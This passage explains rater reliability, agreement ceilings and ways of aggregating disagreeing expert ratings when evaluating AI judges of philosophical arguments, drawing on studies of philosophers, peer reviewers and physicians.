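A developer can get more reliable scores by averaging several people's ratings. The true score stays the same, but if the raters' errors are independent, averaging k ratings divides the error variance by k. Putting this into the formula for reliability gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

ρ_k = kρ₁/[1 + (k − 1)ρ₁]

If one rating has a reliability of 0.5, the average of three has a reliability of 1.5/2 = 0.75, and the average of nine has a reliability of 4.5/5 = 0.9. The first two extra raters add 0.25 and the next six add only 0.15. In *Better Together*, a study of how reliably people could grade intelligence reports, the reliability of the average score followed a similar pattern, rising from about 0.50 with two raters to 0.61 with three and 0.90 with fifteen.

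Readers need to know whether a reported reliability is for one rater or for the average of several, because the two can differ widely. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), the average fluency score from 80 raters had a reliability of 0.98, but the estimate for a single rater was 0.37. The lower figure is the relevant one for a developer who plans to hire one rater.

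The assumption of independent errors is easy to violate. If raters learned from the same teacher to overrate a certain style of argument, adding more of them won't remove the error. Adding raters also won't help much if they see each other's scores before choosing their own. The usual formulas can't separate a mistake that every rater makes from the true score.

### The best score a perfect judge could get

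Noisy ratings also limit how well a model can do when developers test it against them. Suppose a perfect judge gives every critique its true score, T, while the dataset contains Y = T + E, where E is the remaining error after any averaging. The correlation between T and Y is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. If the errors are unrelated to the true scores, the covariance is just σ_T², the variance of the true scores. So:

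correlation = σ_T²/(σ_T σ_Y) = σ_T/σ_Y = √ρ

The reliability, ρ, is σ_T²/σ_Y², so a perfect judge's correlation with the ratings is √ρ. A correlation ceiling of 0.85 implies a reliability of 0.85², or about 0.72.

Many researchers instead use the agreement between two humans as the ceiling. Uto (2026) shows in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* that this is usually too low. Two humans agree less with each other than a perfect judge would agree with their ratings, because both humans' scores contain errors. In a simulation where two raters had a weighted kappa of 0.68 with each other, a judge that knew the true scores reached 0.89 against their average, close to the formula's prediction of 0.90.

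Uto also calculates how well a judge as error-prone as one human would do, which is √(ρ₁ρ), where ρ₁ is the reliability of a single rating. On a collection of essays by English learners, each scored by two people, the average results were:

| | Agreement with the ratings |
|---|---|
| One human rater with another | 0.50 |
| A judge as accurate as one human | 0.58 |
| A perfect judge | 0.82 |

A model that scored 0.65 on these essays would judge them better than a typical human rater but still far from perfectly. The speaking study provides a check on the middle figure. The formula gave 0.60 for that study, and the raters' measured correlation with the group average was 0.62.

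Cooper and colleagues estimate that a model giving the best possible LMCA ratings would score roughly 85, "based on expert inter-rater agreement". According to Epoch AI, the estimate rests on the group's largest rating exercise, which covered about 50 critiques. The group's announcement doesn't give the calculation. If they took the square root of the reliability, 85 is an estimate of the true ceiling, but if they used the typical correlation between one expert and the others, the true ceiling is probably higher. The small sample also makes the estimate imprecise. An ordinary correlation of 0.85 measured on 50 independent items has a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 0.75 to 0.91, so a model that scored 80 might be close to the ceiling or some way below it.

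If the estimate is right and applies to critiques with one rating each, two experts' ratings would correlate at about 0.72, so a second expert who took the test would score around 72. A model could score 78 and predict Cooper's ratings better than most of Cooper's colleagues would. If four experts had rated every critique, the Spearman–Brown formula would put the reliability of their average at 0.91 and the ceiling at about 0.96. The developer could therefore remove some of the gap between a model's score and 100 by paying for more ratings.

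The 2025 draft estimated the ceiling more directly. Cooper and colleagues approximated the truth with the average of the experts' ratings after discussion, and measured its distance from Cooper's ratings. The distance was a weighted average of the differences on the rubric's scores, with half the weight on the overall score. The experts' average differed from Cooper's initial ratings by 0.126 and from the ratings Cooper had double-checked by 0.079, so a perfect judge would look considerably better when tested against the checked ratings. However, the experts' average included Cooper's revised ratings, which probably made both differences a little too small.

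### Agreement is not validity

Reliability is whether a measurement gives the same result each time, while validity is whether it measures the right thing. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is consistent but wrong. Ratings can't be valid if they are mostly noise, but even noise-free ratings may still be invalid.

If ten raters all thought that premise 1 of the Aunt Dahlia argument contained a hidden moral claim, they would give the bad critique a high score and agree perfectly. The ceiling formula would also be misleading, because, as Uto notes, an ideal judge may not be able to reach the calculated ceiling when raters share a bias. A model that had learned the same bias could score higher than a judge that was right.

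A developer can sometimes expose a shared bias by changing something that shouldn't affect the judgement. For example, some model judges favour whichever of two responses comes first, and several of them may agree closely for that reason alone. If the developer swaps the responses, a biased judge will change its verdict. It's harder to design such a test for a philosophical bias, such as giving too much weight to intuitions, because philosophers disagree about how much weight intuitions deserve.

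High agreement may also mean that the task is trivial. Raters who counted the words in each critique would agree almost perfectly, but their counts wouldn't measure whether an objection succeeds. The counts might still help to predict the experts' scores in LMCA. Cooper and colleagues report that the long critiques they wrote themselves were almost always strong, and they suspect that a model could do well on the dataset by noticing patterns like this.

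## How far experts agree in practice

The most detailed measurement of agreement about philosophical arguments comes from the exercise used to estimate LMCA's ceiling. Cooper and colleagues randomly sampled 52 critiques of 19 positions. Cooper, Oesterheld, Nguyen and Kastner rated all 52, Gloor rated the first 43, and Finnveden rated the first 23. They rated independently, then revised their scores after seven or eight hours of discussion.

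The researchers averaged the revised scores and measured how far each set of ratings was from this average. On their measure, a rater who is 0.1 away on every score has a distance of 0.1.

| Ratings | Distance from the experts' final average |
|---|---|
| Experts' first ratings | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| Experts' final ratings | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| Cooper's first ratings | 0.123 |
| Cooper's ratings after rechecking, before the discussion | 0.077 |
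| GPT-5's ratings | 0.169 |

(Cooper's two figures differ slightly from the 0.126 and 0.079 used for the ceiling, because the measure depends a little on which ratings count as the standard.)

Even before discussion, the experts' scores were typically about 0.1 from the group's final scores. That is close on a scale from 0 to 1, but the measure slightly overstates how well they agreed. Clarity, dead weight and single issue make up a fifth of its weight, and the raters gave nearly identical scores for these in the examples that Cooper and colleagues published. If they agreed perfectly on all three, a distance of 0.127 would mean an average gap of about 0.16 on the other criteria.

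Much of the early disagreement was probably error rather than a difference of opinion. Before the discussion, Cooper rechecked nearly all of the sample alone, which removed most of the disagreement that the meetings might otherwise have resolved. Cooper could consult the best model judges while rechecking, but they seemed to help much less than the second look itself. Some of the improvement may have come from changes to the rubric, since Cooper had first rated many of the critiques under earlier versions.

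GPT-5's ratings were further from the average than any expert's first ratings. However, each expert's revised scores made up between a sixth and a quarter of the average, which gave the experts an advantage. A fairer test is whether a colleague or GPT-5 came closer to Cooper's first ratings. Cooper and colleagues ran this test on all the critiques each colleague had rated, most of which were outside the sample.

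| Colleague | Critiques | Colleague's distance from Cooper | GPT-5's distance from Cooper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |
| Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |

All three colleagues came closer than GPT-5, although Kastner's margin of error overlaps with GPT-5's. Newer models have done better on LMCA than GPT-5, so the humans may no longer be ahead.

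### The disagreements that discussion did not settle

Most large disagreements arose because people read a position or a critique differently, or expected different amounts of detail from a successful refutation. Some were about substance, such as whether a line of argument was basically right. Large gaps on correctness often arose simply because someone had estimated the share of true claims by eye and got it wrong.

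Discussion reduced the vast majority of these disagreements to 0.3 or less between any two raters. This is a loose standard for a dataset whose average overall score is only a little above 0.3. But the raters held opposite views about whether one critique's conclusion was true and still largely agreed about how strong the critique was, which directly supports the premise behind LMCA.

Three gaps stayed large. In one case, the raters understood the text differently and continued to find each other's readings implausible.

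Another critique concerned the position that only interference by other people can restrict freedom, so poverty does not make people less free. The critic imagines one person born without legs and another whose government removes their legs just after birth. Neither can ever walk, so the critic finds it odd to call only the first free to walk. Cooper gave this critique an overall score of 0.35, while Kastner and Nguyen gave it 0.70 and Oesterheld 0.78. The example will do little to persuade someone who already thinks that freedom depends on how others treat you, because they will see an obvious difference between the two people.

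The last was about a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic mix, by relocating households if necessary. The critic objects that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Overall scores ranged from 0.13 (Oesterheld) to 0.70 (Kastner). Anyone who proposes forced relocation presumably knows that it limits people's choices, so the proposal may already take this objection into account. But a reader could think that the proposal ignores the most important objection to it, and that the critic was right to raise it.

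### What six raters can show

The exercise shows that people can agree closely about the quality of philosophical arguments, at least after some training in a common rubric. Cooper's colleagues came much closer than GPT-5 to ratings they had never seen, which we would not expect if the scores were only a matter of personal taste.

Philosophers in general might agree less than these six raters did. Four of the six were colleagues, and people who argue about the same questions for years learn to read texts in similar ways. Different readings were the main source of disagreement, so a group with less in common would probably have disagreed more at the start. A specialist in Hegel or medieval theology might not accept the rubric's idea of a good critique at all.

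The discussion may have moved the raters towards better scores, or towards the scores of whoever argued most effectively. Raters were supposed to change a score only for a reason to do with the argument, but this rule only partly prevents the second outcome, because a persuasive colleague can supply bad reasons. The final average is therefore a sensible estimate of the true score, but it can't be used to check whether the raters were right.

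### Philosophers' conclusions and intuitions

There is much more evidence about philosophers' conclusions than about how they rate arguments. David Bourget and David Chalmers ran the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, in which 1,785 philosophers answered a long list of questions. On Newcomb's problem, 39 per cent favoured taking both boxes and 31 per cent favoured taking only the closed one. Two philosophers picked at random from those who took a side would agree about 51 per cent of the time, barely more than the 50 per cent expected by chance. Some other questions divided philosophers less. About 59 per cent thought that free will is compatible with determinism, and about 80 per cent accepted that an external world exists and that we can know about it.

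A contributor to Leiter Reports (2026), a philosophy blog, goes further, claiming that every significant philosophical subject has seen credible disagreement for millennia. Even if that is true, philosophers may still agree on which arguments matter. Cooper and colleagues point out that both sides of an unsettled debate often accept the same arguments as important, which is why philosophy textbooks mainly teach arguments.

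Some arguments depend on reactions that philosophers don't share. In one thought experiment, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and you can save them by turning it onto a track where it will kill one. In another version, you can stop it only by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path. About 63 per cent of the philosophers in the PhilPapers Survey would turn the trolley, but only 22 per cent would push the man, and 56 per cent would not. Critics of utilitarianism often use the footbridge case, because the theory seems to recommend pushing. A rater who would push the man could reasonably give such a critique a low score, and a rater who would not could reasonably give it a high one, even if both understood it correctly.

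Philosophers' reactions also change for irrelevant reasons. In a 2012 study, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave moral cases in different orders to professional philosophers, other academics and non-academics. People who read the footbridge case first were more likely to judge the two trolley cases alike. Order affected philosophers about as much as everyone else, and it also influenced which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. In a 2015 follow-up, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants pause and consider other ways of describing the case. This did not reduce the effect, and philosophers who reported expertise on the issue were no less susceptible.

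Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested verdicts about cases, and raters who work through a rubric may be less affected by order. But the result is still a reason to be careful about the order in which raters see items. By default, LMCA's raters see critiques of the same position one after another, so a weak critique could make the next one look better than it is. The 52-critique exercise used a fixed order, and if that order influenced all the raters in the same direction, it would have increased their agreement without making their scores more accurate.

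Joshua Knobe, an experimental philosopher at Yale, argues that people give conflicting answers to thought experiments because individuals are often pulled both ways at once, not simply because some have one intuition and others the opposite. He says experiments increasingly support this view, in an argument that Weinberg (2026) quotes at length in *Where Intuitions Conflict*. In some studies, people say that both answers are right, for example that an action clearly breaks the law in one sense but does not in a deeper sense. If Knobe is right, explaining why half the respondents said yes would not explain why most of them felt torn.

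Suppose Cooper and Oesterheld each found the case of the two people without legs partly persuasive, but also had intuitions against it. Their scores of 0.35 and 0.78 could then come from similar mixtures of intuitions that each resolved differently. The gap would look like a disagreement between two people, but a similar gap might appear if one person rated the critique on two different days. Cooper's repeat ratings could help test this. Much of the research Knobe discusses concerns ordinary people's intuitions, so it is unclear how far the idea applies to experts. According to The Experimental Philosophy Blog (2026), Knobe and Ivar Hannikainen were running a survey of philosophers' intuitions in July 2026.

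### Philosophers as judges of AI

Experts' standards can also change during a project. Meng, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?*, followed 16 people in philosophy from 2023 to 2025. Only four were professors at the start. Nine were students, three of them undergraduates, and by the researchers' count four people had dropped out by the final year.

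Each year, the participants wrote questions they thought would best distinguish a human philosopher from an AI system. Eleven philosophy professors answered one question each, and a language model answered all of them. The participants then scored the anonymous answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including rigour, depth and originality, using a rubric they had designed together.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
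|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4.5 |
| Average score of the model's answers | 2.85 | 3.75 | 4.35 |
| Average score of the professors' answers | 3.45 | 3.82 | 3.91 |

In interviews, the same people became more sceptical. One professor at first dismissed ChatGPT as "a sophisticated parrot". By 2024 most participants considered AI a useful assistant, but by 2025 they doubted that it could do real philosophy even in principle, because it lacks lived experience and never questions the terms of a problem. Yet that year they scored the model's anonymous answers above the professors' on all six qualities. The gap was smallest for originality (3.8 for the model, 3.6 for the professors), which they had described as uniquely human.

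Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, quotes a later version of the study, in which the researchers conclude that participants "sharpened the boundaries" around genuine philosophy as they came to know AI better. Weinberg suggests that this was partly goalpost-moving and partly a sincere rethinking of what philosophy is. An expert who joined a rating project in 2023 might mean something different by "depth" two years later. A developer who combined the scores could not easily tell whether they differed because the answers had changed or because the rater's standards had.

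Under blind scoring, the professors' answers gained 0.46 points between 2023 and 2025, perhaps because the judges had become more generous or the questions had changed. The model's answers gained 1.50 points, which suggests that more generous marking explains only part of its improvement.

The win over the professors is less impressive than it sounds. Each professor answered a randomly chosen question, which could fall outside their own field, and participants received 40 yuan a year, less than $6. Meng and colleagues also suggest that the rubric may have missed what the participants valued most, such as a willingness to question premises. Their 2025 paper gives average scores but doesn't measure how closely the judges agreed, so a reader can't tell whether most judges preferred the model or a few strongly preferred it.

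A contest now under way has far more senior judges. According to Daily Nous' *Testing AI's Philosophical Writing with a Contest*, the organisers, Elliott Thornley and Zachary Goodsell of the National University of Singapore, assembled the panel themselves. Their announcement, *AI Philosophy Competition*, names 12 philosophers, including David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves, with more to follow. Entrants had until 31 October 2026 to submit essays written mainly by AI and a report on how they produced them.

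The judges know that AI wrote most of every essay, so they can't favour one entry over another because a human wrote it. However, they may mark every essay down because AI wrote most of it, and the contest has no human essays for comparison. The organisers plan to announce the results at the end of January 2027, but a list of winners won't show how far the judges agreed. To show that, the organisers would have to publish each judge's scores from before any discussion. Even then, the 12 named judges all work in the analytic tradition, so close agreement among them would be weak evidence of how philosophers trained in other ways would judge the essays.

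### Peer review and marking

Academic peer review resembles the rating of philosophical arguments, because in both, experts read a long text and judge its quality without an answer key. In 2010, Lutz Bornmann, Rüdiger Mutz and Hans-Dieter Daniel combined 48 studies of how well journal reviewers agree about the same manuscript. Average agreement was 0.34 in studies that used an intraclass or ordinary correlation, and 0.17 in those that used kappa.

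In 2014, the organisers of the machine learning conference now called NeurIPS tested how far whole committees agree by sending 166 papers to two separate committees. The committees reached different decisions on 43 papers, or 26 per cent. Each accepted a little under a quarter of the papers, and at that rate, two committees choosing at random would have disagreed on about 35 per cent. More than half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other. When the organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, the committees disagreed on 23 per cent.

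These results are bad for authors whose careers depend on a decision, but some of the disagreement is useful. Editors often pick reviewers with different knowledge, so that one checks the statistics and another the theory. More agreement would therefore not necessarily be an improvement. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compared human and AI reviews of 60 papers. On its measure of similarity, human reviews of the same paper averaged 0.81 and AI reviews 0.88. An editor would therefore probably learn less from an additional AI review than from an additional human one.

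Reviewers might agree more about a single comment than about a whole paper. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had scientists judge individual comments from human and AI reviews of papers in Nature-family journals. Two scientists assessed each of 908 comments, but they did not answer every question for every comment.

| Question about the comment | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
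|---|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| How significant is it? (three levels) | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Does it give enough evidence? | 88.0% | 0.12 | 0.86 |

The scientists agreed least about significance by raw agreement and AC1, but most by kappa. Kappa is low for the other two questions because the scientists considered most comments correct and well supported.

Raw agreement and kappa need to be read together to show how well the two scientists could identify a bad comment. For comments by human reviewers, raw agreement on correctness was 84.7 per cent and kappa was 0.12. If both scientists called comments wrong equally often, these figures imply that each called about 10 per cent of comments wrong, and that the other agreed with only about a fifth of those judgements. For AI-written comments, raw agreement was 87.6 per cent and kappa was 0.47, which on the same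 assumption implies that the other scientist agreed a little over half the time. The labels on the human-written comments may therefore be unreliable for training a model to spot mistaken criticism, despite the high raw agreement.

People who work together can also disagree about simpler questions. In *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026), two researchers on the same project rated how relevant 280 papers were to their topic, and their kappa was 0.31.

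Agreement can almost disappear when markers have no common instructions. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), five people marked physics essays without a mark scheme. Pairs of markers differed by 6.84 marks on average, and their rankings had an average correlation of 0.054, where 0 means no relationship. The reliability of a single marker was 0.035. Averaging all five would raise it to 0.15, by the Spearman–Brown formula.

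The estimated ceiling for LMCA suggests a correlation of about 0.72 between two of its raters, who use a detailed rubric, compared with 0.34 for journal reviewers. These figures aren't directly comparable, because LMCA mixes excellent critiques with worthless ones, which raises the correlation, whereas few researchers send a journal a worthless paper. A proper comparison would require both groups to rate material with a similar spread of quality.

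### Doctors, other professionals and novices

Medicine has better evidence than philosophy about which advice helps people, but doctors still disagree about how to judge an answer. OpenAI built HealthBench in 2025 with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. It has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria for judging a model's replies. Physicians wrote most of the criteria to apply to only one conversation each, so those criteria can't show whether other physicians would have asked for the same things.

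Several physicians judged the same replies against 34 more general criteria, such as whether a reply sends the user to emergency care when necessary. OpenAI used their judgements to test GPT-4.1 as a grader. The model matched the physicians' judgements better than the average physician did in five of the seven areas that HealthBench covers. This may show that GPT-4.1 was a careful grader, but it also reflects disagreement among the physicians, since a model could hardly have done better than the average physician if they had nearly always agreed.

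Another OpenAI test, GDPval, uses real work from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks and produced their own solutions. Other professionals from the same occupation then compared a human's work with a model's, without knowing which was which. Two human graders agreed with each other 71 per cent of the time, and an automated grader agreed with human graders 66 per cent of the time.

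This is the same kind of judgement as in Marcoci and colleagues' study, where experts agreed on about 81 per cent of pairs and novices on about 71 per cent. But GDPval's graders compared substantial pieces of professional work, while Marcoci's raters chose between explanations of about 160 words, some plainly wrong, so the figures don't show that experienced lawyers and engineers judge no better than crowd workers. As models approach human quality, the two pieces of work also become harder to rank, and agreement will fall even if graders are just as careful.

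To isolate the effect of expertise, researchers need experts and novices to judge the same material. Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues (2024) did this with 320 arguments in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* Experts, novices and several versions of a model judge scored the arguments on 15 dimensions of quality, covering logic, rhetoric and contribution to the wider debate. Researchers can use the separate scores to see whether experts differ from novices mainly on logic, say, or on emotional appeal, which a single overall score would hide.

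But this kind of comparison can't show which group is right, because the arguments came from online debates and nobody has an independent record of which ones were good. If the experts agreed more than the novices, they might have understood the arguments better, or they might have learned the same conventions. Marcoci and colleagues could distinguish between these explanations only because their problems had solutions.

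## What to do when experts disagree

When two philosophers score the same critique 0.1 and 0.9, a developer can ask them to discuss it, let a third person decide, take the average or keep both scores. The best choice depends on why they disagreed. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 papers on disagreement in language data, trace disagreement to the text, the task or the rater. Developers should also distinguish a rater's mistakes, which they should correct, from considered views, which they may want to preserve.

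| Cause | Example from LMCA | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | A rater misjudges how many of a critique's claims are true | Ask the rater to check |
| Different readings | Raters disagree about which claim is a blog post's main conclusion | Clarify the text, or rate each reading separately |
| Unclear instructions | The rubric doesn't settle how much philosophy the imagined reader knows | Amend the rubric and rate the affected items again |
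| Difference of view | Raters have different intuitions about whether someone born without legs is free to walk | Keep the separate scores |

The causes often occur together. Under LMCA's rubric, raters assess a critique's claim that something is counterintuitive by combining their own intuition with a guess about the average person's, but the rubric doesn't specify how much weight to give each. The critique about the two people without legs makes such a claim. Cooper gave it 0.34 for correctness, while the other three raters gave it between 0.90 and 0.95. The raters may have had different intuitions or weighted the two parts differently. A more exact rule would remove only the second kind of disagreement.

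### Separating mistakes from considered views

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tested a way to identify mistaken labels. Four annotators read 500 pairs of short texts, decided whether the first text made the second true, false or neither, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, they judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense, without seeing who had written it. The researchers counted a label as a mistake if nobody who had chosen it still accepted their own explanation.

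In one pair, a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents according to the first text, and inserts can cost as much as $5 according to the second. One annotator answered "true" and another "false", and each later rejected their own explanation. The other two answered "neither" because the first text gave no maximum price, and they stood by this. Two of the three other annotators still accepted the explanation for "false" after its writer had rejected it, so a vote among those three would have kept the mistake.

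By this test, 188 of the 500 pairs had at least one mistaken label. Removing the mistakes raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50, but each pair still had 1.5 different labels on average. The researchers had chosen pairs from a collection known for disagreement, so mistakes may be rarer in ordinary data. Each annotator spent 26 hours on the first round and about 15 more on the second.

Philosophers could do the same with their reasons for a score. A rater who praised the bad Aunt Dahlia critique might withdraw the score after a colleague explains that premise 1 only reports a belief. But the method relies on people recognising their own mistakes. A philosopher who sincerely defends a confusion would pass the test, and the developer would record the confusion as a legitimate view.

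### Discussion and adjudication

Discussion lets raters answer objections as well as read them. LMCA's raters score independently, then discuss large gaps between their scores. The dataset keeps both the original and revised scores.

Two experts followed a similar procedure in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024). They labelled texts separately, without seeing the existing labels, then discussed every text on which they differed and came to agree on nearly all of them. Of the labels they changed, 69.3 per cent changed in the same direction, apparently because one expert had noticed a contradiction that the other had missed. Averaging the original labels would have given both experts equal weight, even though one had missed the contradiction. Averaging can cause the same problem when only one of two philosophers notices a false step in an argument.

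Discussion takes a lot of time, so many projects send disputed items to a senior adjudicator instead. Two people rate each item, and the adjudicator reads the disputed item and both raters' reasons before choosing the final answer. This works well when the disagreement comes from a slip or a plain misreading, as in the disputes a professor settled over whether a Supreme Court opinion had answered yes or no.

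An adjudicator who sees only disputed items will miss the mistakes that both raters made. Suppose each rater independently overlooks a certain kind of flaw 30 per cent of the time. For every 100 critiques with the flaw, exactly one rater will miss it in 42, and the adjudicator can correct those. Both raters will miss it in another nine, which the adjudicator will never see. Raters with similar training will probably make more of the same mistakes. A developer can find some of these shared mistakes by also sending the adjudicator a random sample of items on which the raters agreed.

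If you also measure everyone else's accuracy against the adjudicator's answers, raters who got an item right are marked wrong whenever the adjudicator got it wrong. On a contested question, an adjudicator may simply replace two people's opinions with a third person's.

### When an average misleads

If one rater gives a critique 0.1 and another gives it 0.9, the average is 0.5, which on LMCA's scale typically means that the critique half refutes its position. Neither rater believes this, since one thinks the critique fails almost completely and the other thinks it almost completely succeeds. The average would be the same if both had given it 0.5.

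Training can teach a model to give the score that nobody holds. If developers penalise a model by the square of its error, and half the raters say 0.1 and half say 0.9, then a prediction of m has an average penalty of:

½(m − 0.1)² + ½(m − 0.9)² = (m − 0.5)² + 0.16

The penalty is lowest at m = 0.5, where it is 0.16. A model that matched either group would have a penalty of 0.32.

A developer who sees only the average scores can't tell how the experts' opinions were spread. The four overall scores for the critique about the two people without legs average 0.63, which falls between Cooper's 0.35 and the others' scores of 0.70 or more. The scores for the objection to forced ethnic mixing in residential districts average 0.42, which is close to Cooper's 0.45 and Nguyen's 0.40 but far from Oesterheld's 0.13 and Kastner's 0.70.

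Averaging makes sense when scores differ because of noise. LMCA's raters occasionally found no concrete reason for a small difference in the middle of the scale. If two such scores were 0.4 and 0.5, for example, their average would probably be a better estimate than either one.

### Why more raters may not help

Averaging k ratings divides the error variance by k only if the errors are independent, and raters from one school of thought may make similar ones. Let σ² be the variance of one rater's error and let ρ be the correlation between two raters' errors (earlier, ρ stood for reliability). The sum of k errors contains k variances of σ² and k(k − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average error:

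[kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ²]/k² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

As k grows, (1 − ρ)/k shrinks towards zero, but ρ stays the same. The table gives the remaining error variance as a share of one rater's.

| Raters | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| 12 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

Put another way, a group of k raters with correlation ρ is worth k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent raters. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, applies this to a panel of 12 people with similar training, whose biases correlate at 0.9. For removing bias, they are worth only 1.1 independent people. Averaging still reduces the random variation from one judgement to the next to 0.29 of a single member's, so the panel's scores look much more precise than one person's but are almost as biased.

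Even a moderate correlation means that a developer needs many more raters. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) rearranges the formula to find how many correlated judgements match a given number of independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, a developer would need 21 raters to match three independent ones, and no number of raters would match four.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured correlated errors in a panel of nine language models that judged items with known answers. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1 per cent of the items, whereas independent judges would almost never all be wrong on the same item. Nobody can make the same calculation for philosophers judging contested arguments, because it requires knowing which judgements are errors.

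A bias that every rater shares is even harder to detect, because it causes no disagreement. Suppose philosophers from one school overrate a type of critique by 0.2 on average. The average of ten ratings will be about 0.2 too high, and so will the average of a thousand. Replacing some of these philosophers with others from a different school may help. If eight raters overrate the critique by 0.2 and two underrate it by 0.2, the average bias is 0.12, and with five of each it is zero. But the developer doesn't know the size or direction of either bias, and if one school is right, an equal mix will still be biased by the other school's error.

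### Giving better raters more weight

A developer may also want to give careful raters more influence than careless ones. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate people's error rates without knowing the true answers. They were working on errors in patients' medical records, and *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* applies the model to anaesthetists rating patients' health and dentists examining teeth. For critiques that are either good or bad, the procedure is:

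1. Guess the true labels, for example by majority vote.
2. Use these guesses to estimate how often each rater says "good" when a critique is good and when it is bad.
3. Use the estimated rates to recalculate the probability that each critique is good.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In step 3, the model multiplies the probabilities of the raters' answers. Suppose good and bad critiques are equally common, Anna is right 90 per cent of the time, and Ben and Carl are each right 60 per cent of the time. Anna calls a critique good and the other two call it bad. If the critique is good, the probability of these answers is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If it is bad, the probability is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The chance that it is good is therefore 0.144/(0.144 + 0.036), or 80 per cent, so Anna's answer outweighs the other two.

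The model can also learn that a rater makes one kind of mistake more often than another. If a rater often marks good critiques as bad but almost never marks bad ones as good, their "good" ratings deserve more trust than their "bad" ones.

The model's estimates are reliable only if each item has one true label and raters' errors are independent once that label is fixed. Suppose Ben and Carl studied under the same professor and both dismiss any argument from intuition. They will often agree with each other, which can raise the model's estimates of their accuracy. If those estimates are 90 per cent for each of them and 60 per cent for Anna, and only Anna rates the critique "good", the model will put the chance that it is good at under 2 per cent. Yet Anna may be the only one who has understood it. A simple vote count would at least show that one rater in three thought it was good.

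The method also needs plenty of overlapping ratings. With only two raters, the pattern of their answers can't show which of them is more accurate. Most of LMCA's critiques have just one rating, so Cooper and colleagues could not use the method on most of the dataset.

### Training on the whole spread of ratings

A developer can train a model to predict the distribution of ratings instead of a single answer. Suppose ten philosophers rate a critique, and five say it fails, none say it partly succeeds, and five say it succeeds. The training target, called a soft label, is (0.5, 0, 0.5). If all ten had said it partly succeeds, the target would be (0, 1, 0), so soft labels distinguish a divided panel from one that agrees on the middle rating.

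The model assigns each category a probability, q. If p is the share of raters who chose that category, the usual penalty is −Σ p log q, which is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the raters' shares. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* also trained a model on a spread of probabilities, but centred the spread on one expert's score to allow for imprecision, so it could not represent two opposing groups of experts.

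A few raters give only a rough idea of the distribution. If 80 per cent of philosophers would accept a critique, two philosophers picked at random will both accept it 64 per cent of the time, both reject it 4 per cent of the time, and disagree 32 per cent of the time. When they disagree, their soft label will wrongly show an even split.

A developer can also predict each rater's score separately, to see what Cooper or Kastner would probably say about a new critique. Some models have a separate output for each rater, which requires many ratings from each person. According to Xu and Jurgens, others represent each rater as a list of numbers learned from their ratings, and can handle thousands of people with only a few ratings each. In one such system, the developer can choose the members of a simulated jury and combine their predicted votes. To build a jury of consequentialists this way, a developer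 would first need to collect enough ratings from real consequentialists.

The experimental results are mixed. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) cites studies from 2021 in which models trained on individual labels matched or beat models trained on majority votes at predicting the spread of human answers. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) tested soft labels and individual labels on Arabic comments that people had marked as sexist or not. These methods changed which comments the models handled well more than they changed overall agreement with the annotators. Models trained on soft labels did better on contested comments and worse on unanimous ones, and they predicted disagreement more often than it occurred.

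The models were also poor at finding the contested comments. They ranked a contested comment as more contested than a unanimous one only 1 to 8 percentage points more often than a simple method based on word frequencies did. A developer who hopes that soft labels will teach a model when philosophers are divided should therefore test directly whether they do.

### Whether there should be one answer

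Researchers who call themselves perspectivists think that disagreement between annotators is often information that a dataset should preserve. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* describes weak and strong versions of this view. In the weak version, a correct answer exists and some annotators come closer to it than others, so it makes sense to give those annotators more weight and predict a single label. In the strong version, several answers can be valid, and a model should predict their distribution. The paper recommends the weak version for factual tasks, such as recording whether a bill has passed, and the strong version for evaluative ones, such as judging whether a comment is toxic.

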